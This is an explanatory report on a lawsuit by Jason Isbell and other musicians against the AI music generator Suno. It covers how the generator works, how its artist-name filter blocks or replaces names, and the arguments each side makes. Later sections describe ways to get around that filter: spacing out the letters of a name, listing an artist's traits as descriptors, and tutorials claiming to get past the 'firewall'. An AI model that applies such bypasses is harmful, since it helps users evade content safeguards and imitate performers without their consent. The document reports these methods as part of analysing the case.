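# Suno's blocking of artist names and the tests of whether its music generator still imitates singers

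## How Suno turns words into a song, and what the dispute is about

Suno generates songs, with sung vocals, from a text description. A user types a few words on the company's website and seconds later has two finished audio files. Suno, Inc., which has its offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released a first test version in July 2023. Record labels, collecting societies and independent musicians have since sued it, most of them over the recordings it used to build the system. On 31 August 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a suit that makes no copyright claim. They accuse Suno of selling access to their identities, arguing that when a user types in a musician's name, the service returns a song, a description and a picture that evoke that person. Suno replies that it blocks prompts naming specific artists and exists to help people make original music.

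More than 100 million people have used Suno, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, and by February 2026 it had over 2 million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. In its answer to a copyright suit by record labels, Suno (2026) confirmed that its free plan allows ten songs a day for non-commercial use, while $8 a month buys 500 songs and $24 buys 2,000. Suno assigns to paying subscribers whatever rights it holds in their songs, so a song that sounds like a known singer could be released commercially. Most users don't seem to plan on that, though. Mikey Shulman, the co-founder and chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*,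 a podcast interview from May 2026, that 90 percent of the people on the service on a given day make something, mostly for the fun of making it.

### From a typed request to a finished song

In the same interview, Shulman walks through one request, an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Suno first uses the prompt, the text a user types, to produce lyrics and a description of how the song should sound. Several large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, write the lyrics from "road trip". Suno expands "'90s hip-hop" into a fuller set of cues about genre and style. Such short descriptions of genre, mood, instruments or vocals are called style tags. Users can also supply their own lyrics or ask for an instrumental.

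Suno shows a description beside each song, which gives some idea of how detailed its expansion of a prompt can be. *Class Action Complaint* (Isbell, Lowery and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that begins "soft 70s confessional pop with brushed drums, warm acoustic guitar". The user had typed only the name Carly Simon. It is unclear whether Suno uses this same text to generate the music.

Before generating a song, Suno runs a prompt filter, which is software that checks the prompt and refuses or changes it. An older version refused prompts that named artists. When a user entered "foo fighters", it said that the tags contained an artist's name and asked the user to change them. The newer version uses name replacement, swapping the artist's name for general style words. It tells the user "we've replaced your prompt with similar styles you might like" and continues. For "taylor swift", it substituted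 pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. Shulman (2026), in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, describes the policy similarly, while Isbell and his co-plaintiffs allege that many names get through unchanged. It is unclear from either side's account whether the filter checks only the user's own words or also the text that the language models write.

The lyrics and style tags then go to the audio model, which produces the sound. Shulman stresses that his engineers built little musical theory into it. They did not specify that Western music has twelve tones or that a song consists of vocals and instruments; the model processes everything simply as sound. If that is right, the system has no separate part for singers and no list of voices to choose from. It generates a voice as one pattern in the sound, like the guitar or the echo of the room, so there may be no simple way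 to turn off one person's voice.

Working directly with raw sound takes a lot of computation. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant, with 48,000 numbers per second at the usual high-quality rate. A three-minute song contains 8.64 million numbers, or twice that in stereo. *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the AI research laboratory Kyutai, shows what happens when a model predicts such a list one number at a time. Even at a third of that rate, the 2,048 numbers the model could consider covered only 128 milliseconds, less than a single word. Ten seconds of audio took half an hour to generate on a powerful chip, and the result was speech-like babble in a voice that kept changing.

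The remedy is a neural audio codec. It has one network that compresses sound into a much shorter series of codes and another that rebuilds the sound from them. Each code is a token, an entry from a fixed list, like a word in a dictionary. Isbell and colleagues explain the usual scheme by locating a grain of salt on a chessboard. Naming one of the 64 squares gives its rough position. Placing a smaller chessboard inside that square and naming one of its squares narrows the position, and the process repeats. Four labels can distinguish 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 positions, nearly 17 million. This method is called residual vector quantization. The first code gives a coarse approximation of a moment of sound, and each later code corrects some of what the earlier ones left out. In the plaintiffs' account, the early codes carry instrumentation and overall structure, and the last ones carry details as fine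 as the barely audible qualities of a singer's highest notes. The plaintiffs put the codec's output at 150 steps per second instead of 48,000. At that rate, a three-minute song takes 27,000 steps, each with several codes, which a language-type model can handle.

The audio model then works rather like a chatbot composing a sentence. Given the lyrics, the style tags and the tokens produced so far, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and adds one of them to the sequence. It repeats this process, called autoregression, until the song ends. The main alternative, diffusion, starts from noise and cleans up a whole clip over many passes. According to Sequoia Capital, Suno preferred autoregression because it favours complete songs over crisp short clips. The choice of token normally involves some chance, which would explain why one prompt yields two different songs. Finally, the codec's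 decoder turns the tokens back into a sound wave. The system does not have to look up an old recording and play back parts of it at any stage, and the plaintiffs describe it the same way.

Words can steer the sound because of how the model was trained. Suno has admitted in court that it built its model by showing a neural network tens of millions of recordings, some of them taken from YouTube. During training, the network predicts the tokens of real recordings, and after each attempt the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Text attached to the recordings, known as training metadata, helps with these predictions. It might include a genre, a title or the performer's name. If many recordings are labeled "slow country waltz, female vocal", the network predicts better by linking those words to certain sounds, and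 a user can later use the words to call up the sounds. A performer's name in the metadata would work the same way. Shulman states that Suno deliberately left artist names out, and the musicians allege that it put them in. Without the names, a model could still learn what a much-recorded singer sounds like, but it would not learn to link that sound to her name.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Shulman himself is the source for the lyric-writing language models, the expansion of genre words and the very efficient audio compression. Two further interviews with him, Latent Space's *Making Transformers Sing* and Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), add that Suno turns audio into tokens and uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. On the inner workings of the codec, Isbell and colleagues acknowledge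 that Suno's exact steps "are not completely discernible from public information", and they fill the gap from comparable published systems such as EnCodec. The nested chessboards and the 150 steps per second are therefore reasonable guesses about Suno. The pairing of names with recordings is an allegation. All these accounts also predate the models that Suno launched in September 2026, which it says it built from the ground up, though with technical lessons from the earlier ones.

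### A name, a voice, a style and a recording

"Imitating an artist" can mean at least four different things, though people on both sides of the dispute treat them as one. A song can match a musician in any one of these ways but not the others.

Marit Dunmore, a singer invented for this example, has a low, grainy voice that catches before the high notes. She writes slow country waltzes about ferry towns, with pedal steel guitar and brushed drums. Her best-known recording is "Last Boat", from 2011.

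A user types "Marit Dunmore" and gets a bright dance track with that title. An anonymous tenor sings the name in the chorus, but nothing else in the song matches her. The song is poor evidence that the system holds any information about her, because a language model can copy a name from a prompt into a lyric without linking it to the person.

Another user asks for a drum-and-bass track about football without mentioning Dunmore, and gets one in a voice that her sister would take for hers. This is voice imitation, which is singing that listeners would take for a particular person's voice. The track's style is very different from Dunmore's, and the prompt contained no name for a filter to remove.

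A third song is a waltz about a ferry town, with pedal steel and brushed drums, and the singer sounds like a nineteen-year-old boy. This song matches the artist only in style, which covers genre, instruments, phrasing and themes but not the sound of the artist's voice. Human musicians imitate one another's style all the time.

In the last case, a song opens with the eight seconds of steel guitar that begin "Last Boat", note for note and with the same amplifier hum, then continues with unrelated music. This reproduces part of an existing recording, one fixed performance, which a record label may well own instead of Dunmore. The melody and words of "Last Boat" are the composition, which is separate property, and somebody could copy them without using the recording.

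Real output seldom separates style from voice so cleanly. A request for something like Dunmore will most likely produce a song close to her style in a voice of roughly her type, and each probably makes the other sound more like her. If the song already has the steel guitar and the ferry, a similar low voice may pass for hers, especially if the listener knows what the user typed. The distinction is also hard to apply to instrumentalists. One of the plaintiffs, Eduardo Calle, is a saxophonist, and the musicians argue that a player's tone identifies him much as a voice identifies a singer. The definitions used here count a saxophone tone as style, though Calle would disagree.

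Each side's argument includes a step that needs support. Shulman explains that Suno kept artist names out of the training metadata because it did not want "music that sounds like existing artists". But leaving a name out of the labels does not show that the finished audio won't sound like that artist. The musicians infer from a name producing a fitting song that the model stores the person's identity under that name. They do not claim to own any genre or style, and none of their claims depends on an output reproducing a particular recording.

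The copyright suits concern recordings, mostly the copying of them to train Suno's model. Universal Music Group and Sony Music do not appear to allege that Suno's songs infringe their recordings, as Suno noted in its answer.

### The case so far

The musicians' suit has moved quickly for federal litigation:

- 31 August 2026: Isbell, Calle, David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, and the blues musician Guy Forsyth file a proposed class action in federal court in Boston. Its 17 counts rely on rights of publicity, which under US state law control the commercial use of a person's name, likeness and, in many states, voice, and on Illinois' biometric privacy law.
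- Early September: Suno calls the claims meritless and points to its blocking of artist names.
- 9 September: Suno launches its v6 models, developed with Warner Music Group, BMG and the distributor Believe, and announces that it will retire the older ones. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, tells Axios that v6 learned from licensed Warner music and from Suno's user data, and that users still cannot directly request a song in a known artist's likeness.
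- 18 September: Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports that the two labels, in a new lawsuit, accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.
- 3 November: Suno moves to dismiss the musicians' suit. Using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech, the company argues, according to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*.
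- 24 November: the musicians file an amended complaint with 16 more plaintiffs, which makes 20. Costa (2026), in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, calls the country trio the highest-profile act to join so far.
- 25 November: Judge Angel Kelley denies the motion to dismiss in light of the new filing.

The denial in the last of these entries seems to leave Suno's arguments undecided, because an amended complaint replaced the one that the motion attacked. The company can presumably make those arguments again. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, presents the denial as the judge keeping the case alive, which is true in a sense but easy to misread as a rejection of Suno's arguments.

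The amendment also added tests of v6, because the demonstrations in the August complaint used versions 4.5, 5 and 5.5, all among the models that Suno said it would retire nine days later. According to Houghton, the plaintiffs allege that entering Franz Nicolay's name still produces accordion-led folk-punk, and that entering the name of the late salsa bandleader Willie Colón produces trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno responds that its current models convert artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics. As of 5 December 2026, no further filings in the case had been reported, and no court had ruled on the merits of the musicians' claims.

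## Suno's case: names are blocked and the music is new

Suno had most of its answer ready before the musicians sued. In *The Future of Music*, published five weeks after the major labels filed their first copyright suit, Shulman (2024) listed "disallowing artist-based descriptions" among the controls that keep the product original. In June 2026 Brody, the product chief, described the company's safeguards at length on LinkedIn. In *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards*, Wieduwilt (2026) reads that post as trying to win the music industry's trust before the first licensed model came out. A spokesperson restated the safeguards in July, after a hack exposed code that pointed to YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius as sources of Suno's training data. Shulman restated them on 6 August.

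When Isbell sued at the end of that month, a Suno spokesperson said the company exists to help people create original music, "not to trade on anyone's name" (Complete Music Update, *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights*, 2026). The company stood by its protections, "including blocking prompts for specific artists' names or copyrighted songs".

Together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

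1. Suno does not use artist names as a category of training metadata, so its model does not learn what a given name sounds like.
2. The prompt filter blocks or changes prompts that name an artist, a song or an album.
3. Suno screens uploaded audio and lyrics, so users cannot feed in somebody else's work and ask for more of it.
4. The finished songs contain no pieces of existing recordings.

Therefore, Suno makes new music and does not trade on anyone's name. The company has made these points on different occasions, the fourth in its defense against a copyright suit.

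Suno's argument is stronger than a list of separate safeguards because its premises support each other. An artist's identity could get into a song through the training data, the words a user types or the audio a user supplies, and Suno claims to have covered all three. The premise about training data matters most. No filter catches every misspelling, but if the audio model has never learned who "Jason Isbell" is, a misspelling that gets past the filter won't make it imitate him. If the model has learned the name, the filter is the only safeguard against users typing it.

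### Leaving names out of the training data

In Wieduwilt's summary, Brody's reason for the first premise is that teaching a model artists' names pushes it toward copying those artists. This fits how training works, because if the name of an invented singer, "Marit Dunmore", never accompanies her recordings in training, the network has no basis for linking it to her low, grainy voice. The premise, if true, would also rule out the most literal version of the plaintiffs' claim, that the audio model itself holds an index of musicians by name.

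The wording varies a little, though. Brody in June and the spokesperson in July both said that Suno does not use artist names "as a category of training metadata". In his August post, Shulman dropped "as a category" and said that Suno chose not to use artist names in its training metadata. "Category" most naturally means a database field, like genre or year. Deleting the artist field would leave names that appear elsewhere, such as in a video title like "Marit Dunmore – Last Boat (live)" or the name of a self-titled album. Suno may well have removed those names too, as Shulman's wording suggests, but the June and July statements would be true even if it hadn't.

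Even the broader claim covers only the audio model. The language models that expand prompts were presumably trained on ordinary text, which includes many descriptions of musicians. If a language model trained on reviews of Dunmore's albums received her name, it could write "slow country waltz, low grainy female voice, pedal steel". An audio model trained without her name could then follow that description. So typing a name could still produce a fitting song even if the first premise is true.

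Shulman makes a fairly modest claim for the training choices that Suno calls "Original Creation, By Design". He writes that they "reduce the risk of unauthorized reproductions". That leaves some risk, and reproducing a song is different from imitating a singer's voice.

### From refusing a name to replacing it

Suppose a user types "a Marit Dunmore song about my sister's wedding". Both versions of the prompt filter must first recognize the name, presumably by comparing the words with a stored list of artists. If they miss it because the user misspelled it or the artist is obscure, both let the prompt through unchanged.

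If the older version recognizes the artist's name, it refuses the request, as it did with "foo fighters". The user then has to rewrite the prompt, but she can see from the refusal message what to disguise if she wants to try again.

The newer version, which replaces names, might turn Dunmore's name into "country, waltz, singer-songwriter" and keep the mention of the wedding. Klein reports that Suno gives the example of "Duran Duran" in its November motion, which becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock".

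Suno switched from refusing prompts that contain artists' names to replacing the names, probably at some point between 2024 and August 2026. In GZERO Media's *A legal battle awaits AI songwriters*, which mentions the Biden campaign and so probably dates from 2024, a reporter describes Suno declining a request because it contained an artist's name, then accepting a variant. The songs sounded nothing like the artist, as Suno would have wanted. Shulman's post of 6 August 2026 describes name replacement, so the switch predates v6.

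Suno's public descriptions do not show a clean switch from one version to the other:

| Date | Who | What happens to an artist's name |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Shulman | Suno disallows "artist-based descriptions" in requests |
| July 2026 | Spokesperson, quoted by Isbell and colleagues | Filters "block or prevent" the use of artist, song or album names |
| August 2026 | Shulman | Suno removes the name and redirects the request toward musical characteristics |
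| September 2026 | Spokesperson, quoted by Complete Music Update | Suno is "blocking prompts" for artists' names |
| Early November 2026 | Suno's motion, reported by Klein | Suno translates the name into descriptive tags |
| Late November 2026 | Spokesperson, reported by Houghton | Current models convert the name into a general description |

"Blocking prompts" in September and converting names in November very probably refer to the same safeguard, which blocks the artist's name but lets the rest of the request through. Shulman had already described replacing names a month before the September statement, and in his post he treats the two descriptions as compatible. He writes that Suno has "never allowed prompts for specific artists" and that it "instead" removes the name and redirects the request.

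Most people would take "blocking prompts" to mean that the request fails. When the filter replaces an artist's name instead, the request succeeds, and the user probably gets a song closer to the artist's style than she would have without the name. This makes the September wording misleading, even if nobody intended it to be. The difference also matters to the musicians, who complain that Suno benefits commercially from their names, because a replaced name still helps determine how the song sounds.

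How much information about the artist remains depends on the words that replace the name. Suno's example favors its case, because new wave, synth-pop and pop rock would describe Tears for Fears about as well as Duran Duran, and none of those tags describes Simon Le Bon's voice. If all replacements are this general, the filter removes nearly everything that identifies a particular band. More detailed descriptions would keep more. *The Name-Free Gap*, a study using a small version of the music generator MusicGen, found that descriptions without a name could recover much of the effect of naming the artist.

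Replacing a name also requires some part of Suno's system to identify the artist. The musicians stress this, according to Complete Music Update, arguing that the offer of "similar styles" shows that Suno identified the person behind the name and used information connected to it. That seems right, but the information might be no more than the genre listed in an encyclopedia entry. Suno could keep a table of artists and genres entirely separate from the audio model, and the first premise would still hold.

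A working replacement filter also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a user types only a blues guitarist's name and gets a blues song, the filter may have missed the name, or it may have swapped it for "blues" as designed. Shulman's "never allowed" is also ambiguous. It could be true as a description of company policy even if many names got through, but the plaintiffs' tests could contradict it as a claim about what the software blocks.

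### Uploaded songs and lyrics

A user can try to make the generator imitate a singer without typing the singer's name. Paying subscribers can upload audio for Suno to use as inspiration or source material, and users can supply their own lyrics. Without any checks, a user could upload "Last Boat" and ask for something similar.

Suno uses outside companies to screen this material. Shulman names Audible Magic, which recognizes audio, and Musixmatch, which has a large database of lyrics. Brody adds ACRCloud, which also recognizes audio. Audio recognition usually relies on fingerprinting. The software reduces a recording to a compact pattern, based for instance on which frequencies are strongest at each moment, and searches for that pattern in a database of known recordings. It can often identify a song from a few seconds of noisy sound. Software can compare lyrics directly as text.

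If this screening works, it blocks the most direct way to copy an existing song. It would do less to protect a voice, because an ordinary audio fingerprint identifies a recording, not the singer. Suppose a fan records Dunmore trying out an unreleased tune at a small concert and uploads the file. The database would have no recording to match, even though the voice is hers.

The third premise also has little bearing on the musicians' main demonstrations, in which someone typed a name and uploaded nothing. The useful safeguard there would be to test the finished audio for resemblance to a known singer or recording. Shulman describes the outside screening only for uploaded audio and lyrics. According to Wieduwilt, Brody said in June that Suno was still developing its own audio fingerprinting and impersonation detection.

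Suno's rules cover some of what the software misses. They prohibit trying to recreate existing songs and using anyone's voice or likeness without permission. Shulman writes that the company's Trust & Safety team reviews content and investigates reports, and that penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Suno can therefore punish a user who sets out to impersonate Dunmore, but it is less clear how the rules would apply to someone who asks for a country waltz and gets her voice without intending to.

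### What counts as new music

The fourth premise is probably the least controversial, because both sides agree that the system does not need to paste in old recordings. Suno relied on this in August 2025, when it asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the independent musician Anthony Justice and 5th Wheel Records. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*, the company argued that its outputs are entirely new sounds and contain nothing like a sample (a piece of an earlier recording).

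Suno (2025) argued in the motion that even a close imitation would not infringe the copyright in a recording, because a new recording infringes only if it "borrows the actual sounds of the original". On that view, a band could re-record "Last Boat" with a singer who sounds exactly like Dunmore, and the owner of the original recording would have no claim. The band might still need permission to use the melody and words.

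This may be a strong answer to a record label, but it does not help much against Isbell. A song can consist entirely of new sounds and still imitate someone's voice. A good impressionist's sounds are new too, and the act works because the audience recognizes the voice. The fourth premise supports the claim that Suno makes new recordings, but not that the singers on them will be unfamiliar.

Shulman's 2024 post makes a broader case for originality. He writes that Suno learns the "grammar" of music and then invents new music around it, much as a kid learns to write rock songs by listening religiously to rock. The comparison explains how a system could learn from existing songs and produce a new one, but it works less well for singing. A teenager who has listened to Dunmore for years will still sound mostly like himself when he sings. Suno's model has no voice of its own, so any voice it generates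 comes from patterns it learned from recordings. It could combine those patterns into a singer who resembles nobody in particular, and perhaps it usually does, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that.

### "More of a Jason Isbell vibe"

Suno's best general argument, which does not depend on its filter, is that musicians and producers have always used names as shorthand for a sound. In the November motion, as Klein describes it, the company's lawyers imagine a studio producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" and see "nothing unlawful" in using a musician's name this way. They tie the argument to the First Amendment, but it has some force even apart from the law.

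Names are often more precise than genre words. "Americana" covers many kinds of music, but a guitarist asked for "a Jason Isbell vibe" knows roughly how loud to play and what kind of song to expect. Some names have become ordinary musical terms, like the Bo Diddley beat, a syncopated rhythm that many bands have used. People looking for bandmates list their favorite artists, and critics compare new singers to old ones. Nobody seriously thinks the producer in Suno's example owes Isbell money, and the band can sell the resulting song. Amateurs arguably need this shorthand even more than professionals. Many Duran Duran fans don't know that the band's genre is called new wave, so a service meant to let anyone make music has good reason to recognize artist names.

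Name replacement fits this argument well. When the guitarist hears Isbell's name, he translates it into tone, tempo and chords he can play. The filter does this more crudely when it replaces a band's name with three genres. If translating a name into a style is legitimate in the studio, it is hard to see why software should have to refuse the request. The musicians also say they don't own styles, so the two sides may be closer on this point than they sound.

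But a producer normally says this to people who keep their own voices. The guitarist may change his tone and the singer her phrasing, but the voice on the recording is still hers. If the producer wanted someone to pass for Isbell, he probably wouldn't call it a "vibe." With a generator, the same words can change the singer's voice as well as the guitars. So the argument is a good defense of imitating a style, but it mostly doesn't apply to imitating a voice.

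The idea that an artist's name is only shorthand for a genre also fits poorly with Suno's account of its training. If it were true, teaching the model a name should be about as harmless as teaching it the word "Americana". Yet Brody defends leaving the names out by saying that they push a model toward copying the artists. Suno can argue, without strictly contradicting itself, that names don't work on its service and that it would be lawful if they did. But Brody's reasoning seems to imply that a name can make a music model imitate a particular artist more closely than the producer's shorthand suggests.

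## The musicians' case: the name works as a key to a person's identity

Suno's lawyers treat "a Jason Isbell vibe" as a way of describing music. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs say his name is a "retrieval key" in Suno's product, meaning that typing it gives the user access to what the system has learned about him. They call such a product "name-indexed", and most of their case depends on that idea.

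Isbell and colleagues maintain that when a prompt contains only a musician's name, the song, description and picture Suno produces all evoke that musician. Isbell's name, for example, produced an Americana song with what they call his "characteristic clear male vocals and country twang", in a passage that Music Business Worldwide quotes. Since the user supplied no genre, instrument or mood, anything in the song that points to Isbell must come from the way Suno designed and trained the system. The musicians conclude that the system holds his "identifying attributes", such as timbre and phrasing, in a form that users can retrieve by typing his name. Because Suno charges for the system, they say, it is selling access to him.

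If a stranger hears the name "Marit Dunmore" and at once hums a slow waltz about a ferry, it is hard to deny that he learned about her somewhere, even without looking inside his head. The musicians apply the same reasoning to Suno. They add that names work for blues, salsa, reggaeton, ska punk and Hawaiian music, and they take this range as a sign that Suno designed the feature deliberately.

The musicians also argue that Suno built the ability to imitate singers before anyone typed a prompt, and that the demonstrations only reveal it. This is their answer to the objection that their own side caused the songs by typing the prompts. For the same reason, they don't think a user's artistic purpose excuses the company.

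The argument's weak point is the word "system". The argument shows that some part of Suno's product contains information about Isbell, but not which part. If a language model turns his name into style words, the audio model may never receive the name. The musicians use "platform" and "model" interchangeably. Where the information is stored hardly matters if they are claiming that the platform responds to names, but it is decisive if they are claiming that the audio model's weights store Isbell's voice under his name. The range of genres doesn't show where the information is stored, because a language model trained on text about thousands of musicians would handle salsa and ska punk equally well.

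The musicians allege that Suno paired names with recordings in training, but partly "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes without firsthand proof. They reason that scraped recordings come with performers' names attached, and that without such pairings the model could not respond to names. The second point assumes that the audio model itself responds to the names. Suno denies the pairing, and if its filter turns every name into tags first, as the company says, the audio model never receives the names.

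### What the musicians do not claim

The musicians claim no ownership of country, Americana or "any genre, style, or musical idea", and they do not object to every listing or mention of a musician by name. They also do not try to show that any song copies a recording. They say that Suno would have violated their rights just as much if it had licensed all of its training music, because a record label can license a recording but the performer's identity still belongs to the performer.

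The musicians do not need a perfect likeness either. They argue that a song well short of a musician's talent still counts if Suno's system used her name to produce it. They rely on *White v. Samsung*, a case about an advertisement with a robot in a wig. The musician also does not have to be famous. She could be a session player known only to people who read liner notes. They say that if Suno's system can do something with her name, her identity is valuable enough for Suno to use.

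With these limits, the musicians avoid a copyright fight and an argument over how close each imitation is. But giving up any claim to style leaves them with fewer features to cite as their own. Suno described Isbell's song as "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar", and the musicians agree that anyone may make such a song. Clear male vocals and a twang would fit many country singers.

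Their theory makes more sense if the wrong is using the name, whatever the music sounds like. Suppose one user types "slow country waltz about a ferry", another types "Marit Dunmore", and by chance they get the same song. On this theory, Suno has wronged Dunmore only in the second case. That is odd but not absurd, since a perfume company that puts a singer's name on a bottle without asking has used her name even if the same perfume also sells under another label.

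But the perfume company displays the name to attract buyers, while Suno's user supplies the name herself. The musicians respond that ordinary advertising pushes an identity at the public, whereas Suno builds it into the product and lets users "pull that identity on demand". They consider both practices commercial. Suno answers with its example of the studio producer, who also uses a name to say what he wants. The two sides disagree about what a name is for, and a better test of Suno's songs would not resolve that.

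The proposed class has a related problem. Nearly all of its subclasses consist of musicians "whose names are or have been accepted as prompts in Suno". But Suno could treat Dunmore's name as ordinary words and generate a dance track in which an anonymous tenor sings it. She would then belong to the class even though nothing in the song related to her except her name. Elsewhere the musicians use a narrower criterion, whether Suno made the person's identity usable. That fits their theory better, but it would be harder to check for millions of people.

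### How a search engine differs

Search engines and streaming services also index musicians by name and make money from it. The musicians write that a name on a streaming service helps a listener find the musician or her licensed work, whereas on Suno it "points inward to a capability built into Suno's model".

This distinction works well for plain search, but less well for the "artist radio" that many streaming services offer, where a listener picks an artist and the service plays similar songs by other people. To do this, the service has to compute something about the artist, and her name gives access to it. Yet few people would say that the service had taken her identity.

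The musicians could reply that the radio plays real musicians, who earn royalties, and doesn't manufacture a stand-in for Dunmore. That seems like the more important difference, but it depends on how closely Suno's song resembles hers. If the song could pass for Dunmore's, it can take her place, and the comparison with search fails. Suno looks more like the radio if the song is just another country waltz. So the musicians' case probably depends on resemblance more than they admit. FindLaw, a legal information site, also emphasizes resemblance, focusing on AI that takes "the things that make a performer sound like themselves". Suno does not appear to have answered the search comparison directly.

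### What the filter gives away

The musicians also cite Suno's main safeguard as evidence against the company. They argue that replacing a name confirms that the system can identify exactly whom the user means.

The newer version does recognize artists' names, but the older version recognized them just as well when it refused requests, and the musicians consider the older version better. Name recognition is also not evidence about the audio model, because the filter could use a separate list of artists and genres.

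A name that the filter misses is better evidence. If a user types "t a y l o r s w i f t", the filter doesn't react, and the song still fits her style, something other than the filter must have connected the text to her. It could still be a language model that rewrites prompts, but Suno can't attribute the result to the filter's own list.

The replacement argument is more convincing as a point about Suno's choices, because the company could have kept refusing. When someone entered the name of the salsa singer Hector Lavoe, the filter flagged it, but Suno then produced a salsa song without a new prompt. Even if Suno uses only general musical descriptions, as it says, entering the name still helped the customer.

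The musicians also argue that a filter comes too late. They call it an "end-layer constraint", which limits what users can get out of the model without removing what the model has learned. They are right about how neural networks work, since checking a prompt does not change any weights. This argument also explains why they seek a court order that, according to Music Business Worldwide, would bar Suno from capturing and storing musicians' identifying attributes without consent, as well as from exploiting them, so even a perfect filter would not satisfy them.

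But this argument fits awkwardly with the claim that a name works as a retrieval key. If a filter blocked every spelling of every name, names would no longer retrieve anything. The musicians could still complain about what Suno took and kept, but they could no longer use name-only prompts to prove it.

Suno denies having taught its models artists' names and says it built v6 from scratch with licensed music. According to Houghton, the musicians respond that a label's license for recordings does not cover the performer's identity. 송 (2026), in *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발*, writes that the musicians repeated their tests by entering every musician's name from the original complaint into v6, and that they allege it accepted all the names and produced matching results.

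If they are right about v6, there are at least two possible explanations. The new audio model may have learned the names again, or the names may be stored in another part of the product, such as the language models, which a new audio model would not change. The second explanation would support Suno's position on training, but not on whether its product responds to names. Campbell also reported a separate allegation about v6 by Universal and Sony. If true, it would mean the older, unlicensed recordings could influence the new model too, though the allegation doesn't specifically concern names.

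Finally, the musicians hold Suno responsible for the filter's gaps. Suno decides which names to block, how exact a match must be, whether to check for spaces between letters and whether to look for a name inside a longer request. Isbell and colleagues call each of these an engineering choice, and they infer that Suno wants "public deniability" while it keeps a feature that users like.

The point about choice is persuasive, at least for spaced-out letters, which software can detect easily. The motive is less certain, because a stricter filter could also block innocent prompts. Always blocking the name of the rapper Common, for example, would interfere with many prompts that use the ordinary word. That doesn't explain why Suno accepted "Carly Simon", a name with no everyday meaning, when it flagged Lavoe's. The company may have had commercial reasons, or its list may just be incomplete. It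 does not seem to have explained publicly how it decides which names to block.

### Tutorials with referral links

The musicians accuse Suno of paying people who teach users to get past the filter. They allege, on information and belief, that Suno gives some video creators a referral link and a commission for tutorials that bring in paying subscribers, and they describe two such creators.

In February 2026, Jamie Aplin published a YouTube video called *How to sound like a specific Artist in Suno (without using their name)*. According to the musicians, he explains how to "get around" the restriction on names and still get a similar-sounding track. He says that Suno contacted him and offered him an affiliate link. He also sells prompts for music that resembles a named act.

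The other video, from November 2025, is from the channel Tim Makes Media. Its creator asked for "Justin Bieber's tone and phrasing", named Bieber twice in the prompt, and thought he had perhaps "made it through the firewall". The musicians say that an excerpt in the video sounds identifiably like Bieber, although the creator notes that some sections lose fidelity. They add that a user could use another Suno feature to save the best few seconds as a reusable voice.

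If this is accurate, Suno would be paying commission on subscriptions that some people bought in order to sound like a star, which is awkward for a company that says it does not profit from anyone's name. But that would not mean Suno paid for the video itself. An affiliate usually earns money on any sale through the link, and Aplin may have chosen his subject without asking Suno.

To close this gap, the musicians cite the Suno Spark Program, a separate scheme that pays creators to promote the service. Its terms require creators to submit promotional content for "review and written approval" and let Suno demand changes or removal. This shows that Suno can control its promoters closely. However, the cited terms took effect on 30 July 2026, months after both videos, and the musicians do not say that either creator belonged to the program. Klein's account of the November motion contains no reply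 to the affiliate allegation, and Suno does not appear to have answered it elsewhere.

The tutorials also support the retrieval-key theory less strongly than the musicians suggest. Aplin promises an artist's sound without the name, and Travis Nicholson, a creator with no disclosed financial tie to Suno, recommends "descriptors" for the same purpose. The musicians see this as further evidence that Suno organized its product around particular identities. But the model could equally be responding to descriptions of sound, some combinations of which happen to suggest a famous person. If descriptions work well enough, users don't need the artist's name.

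### What customers are paying for

Finally, the musicians argue that an artist's identity is "an essential part of what Suno is selling", because being able to imitate a favorite artist gives people a reason to subscribe and stay. They also allege, on information and belief, that it is a central driver of the company's valuation.

The musicians' best evidence may be Suno's own licensing deals. When Warner Music Group announced its agreement with Suno in November 2025, it promised artists "full control" over whether and how their names, likenesses and voices are used in new AI-generated music. BMG's August 2026 deal likewise covers artists who choose to take part. The musicians argue that the deals show Suno and its partners know that using a performer's identity requires separate consent. The deals also suggest that Suno sees commercial value in offering artists' identities, at least with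 permission.

Klein notes that Suno withdrew an advertisement involving Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorized it. Although the incident concerns Suno's marketing rather than its generator, it makes "not to trade on anyone's name" harder to accept as a description of everything the company does.

None of this shows how much of Suno's revenue depends on names. The musicians don't say what share of prompts contain one, or how many subscribers would leave if names stopped working. Most users may just want a funny song for a friend's birthday, which would fit Shulman's account of why people use the service. Suno's logs could probably show how often people type musicians' names. The musicians could ask for them if the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

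## What the tests showed

Until a court makes Suno hand over its logs, outsiders can only test it by typing prompts and listening to the output. The musicians' lawyers, a few journalists and the major record labels have all done this, on different versions of Suno. The lawyers wanted to show that typing an artist's name affects the output. The journalists mostly wanted to find out whether Suno's safeguards work, and the labels looked for signs that Suno had trained its model on their recordings. None of them set out to measure how closely a generated voice matches a real one, though readers may mistake the results for such a measurement.

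### The musicians' demonstrations

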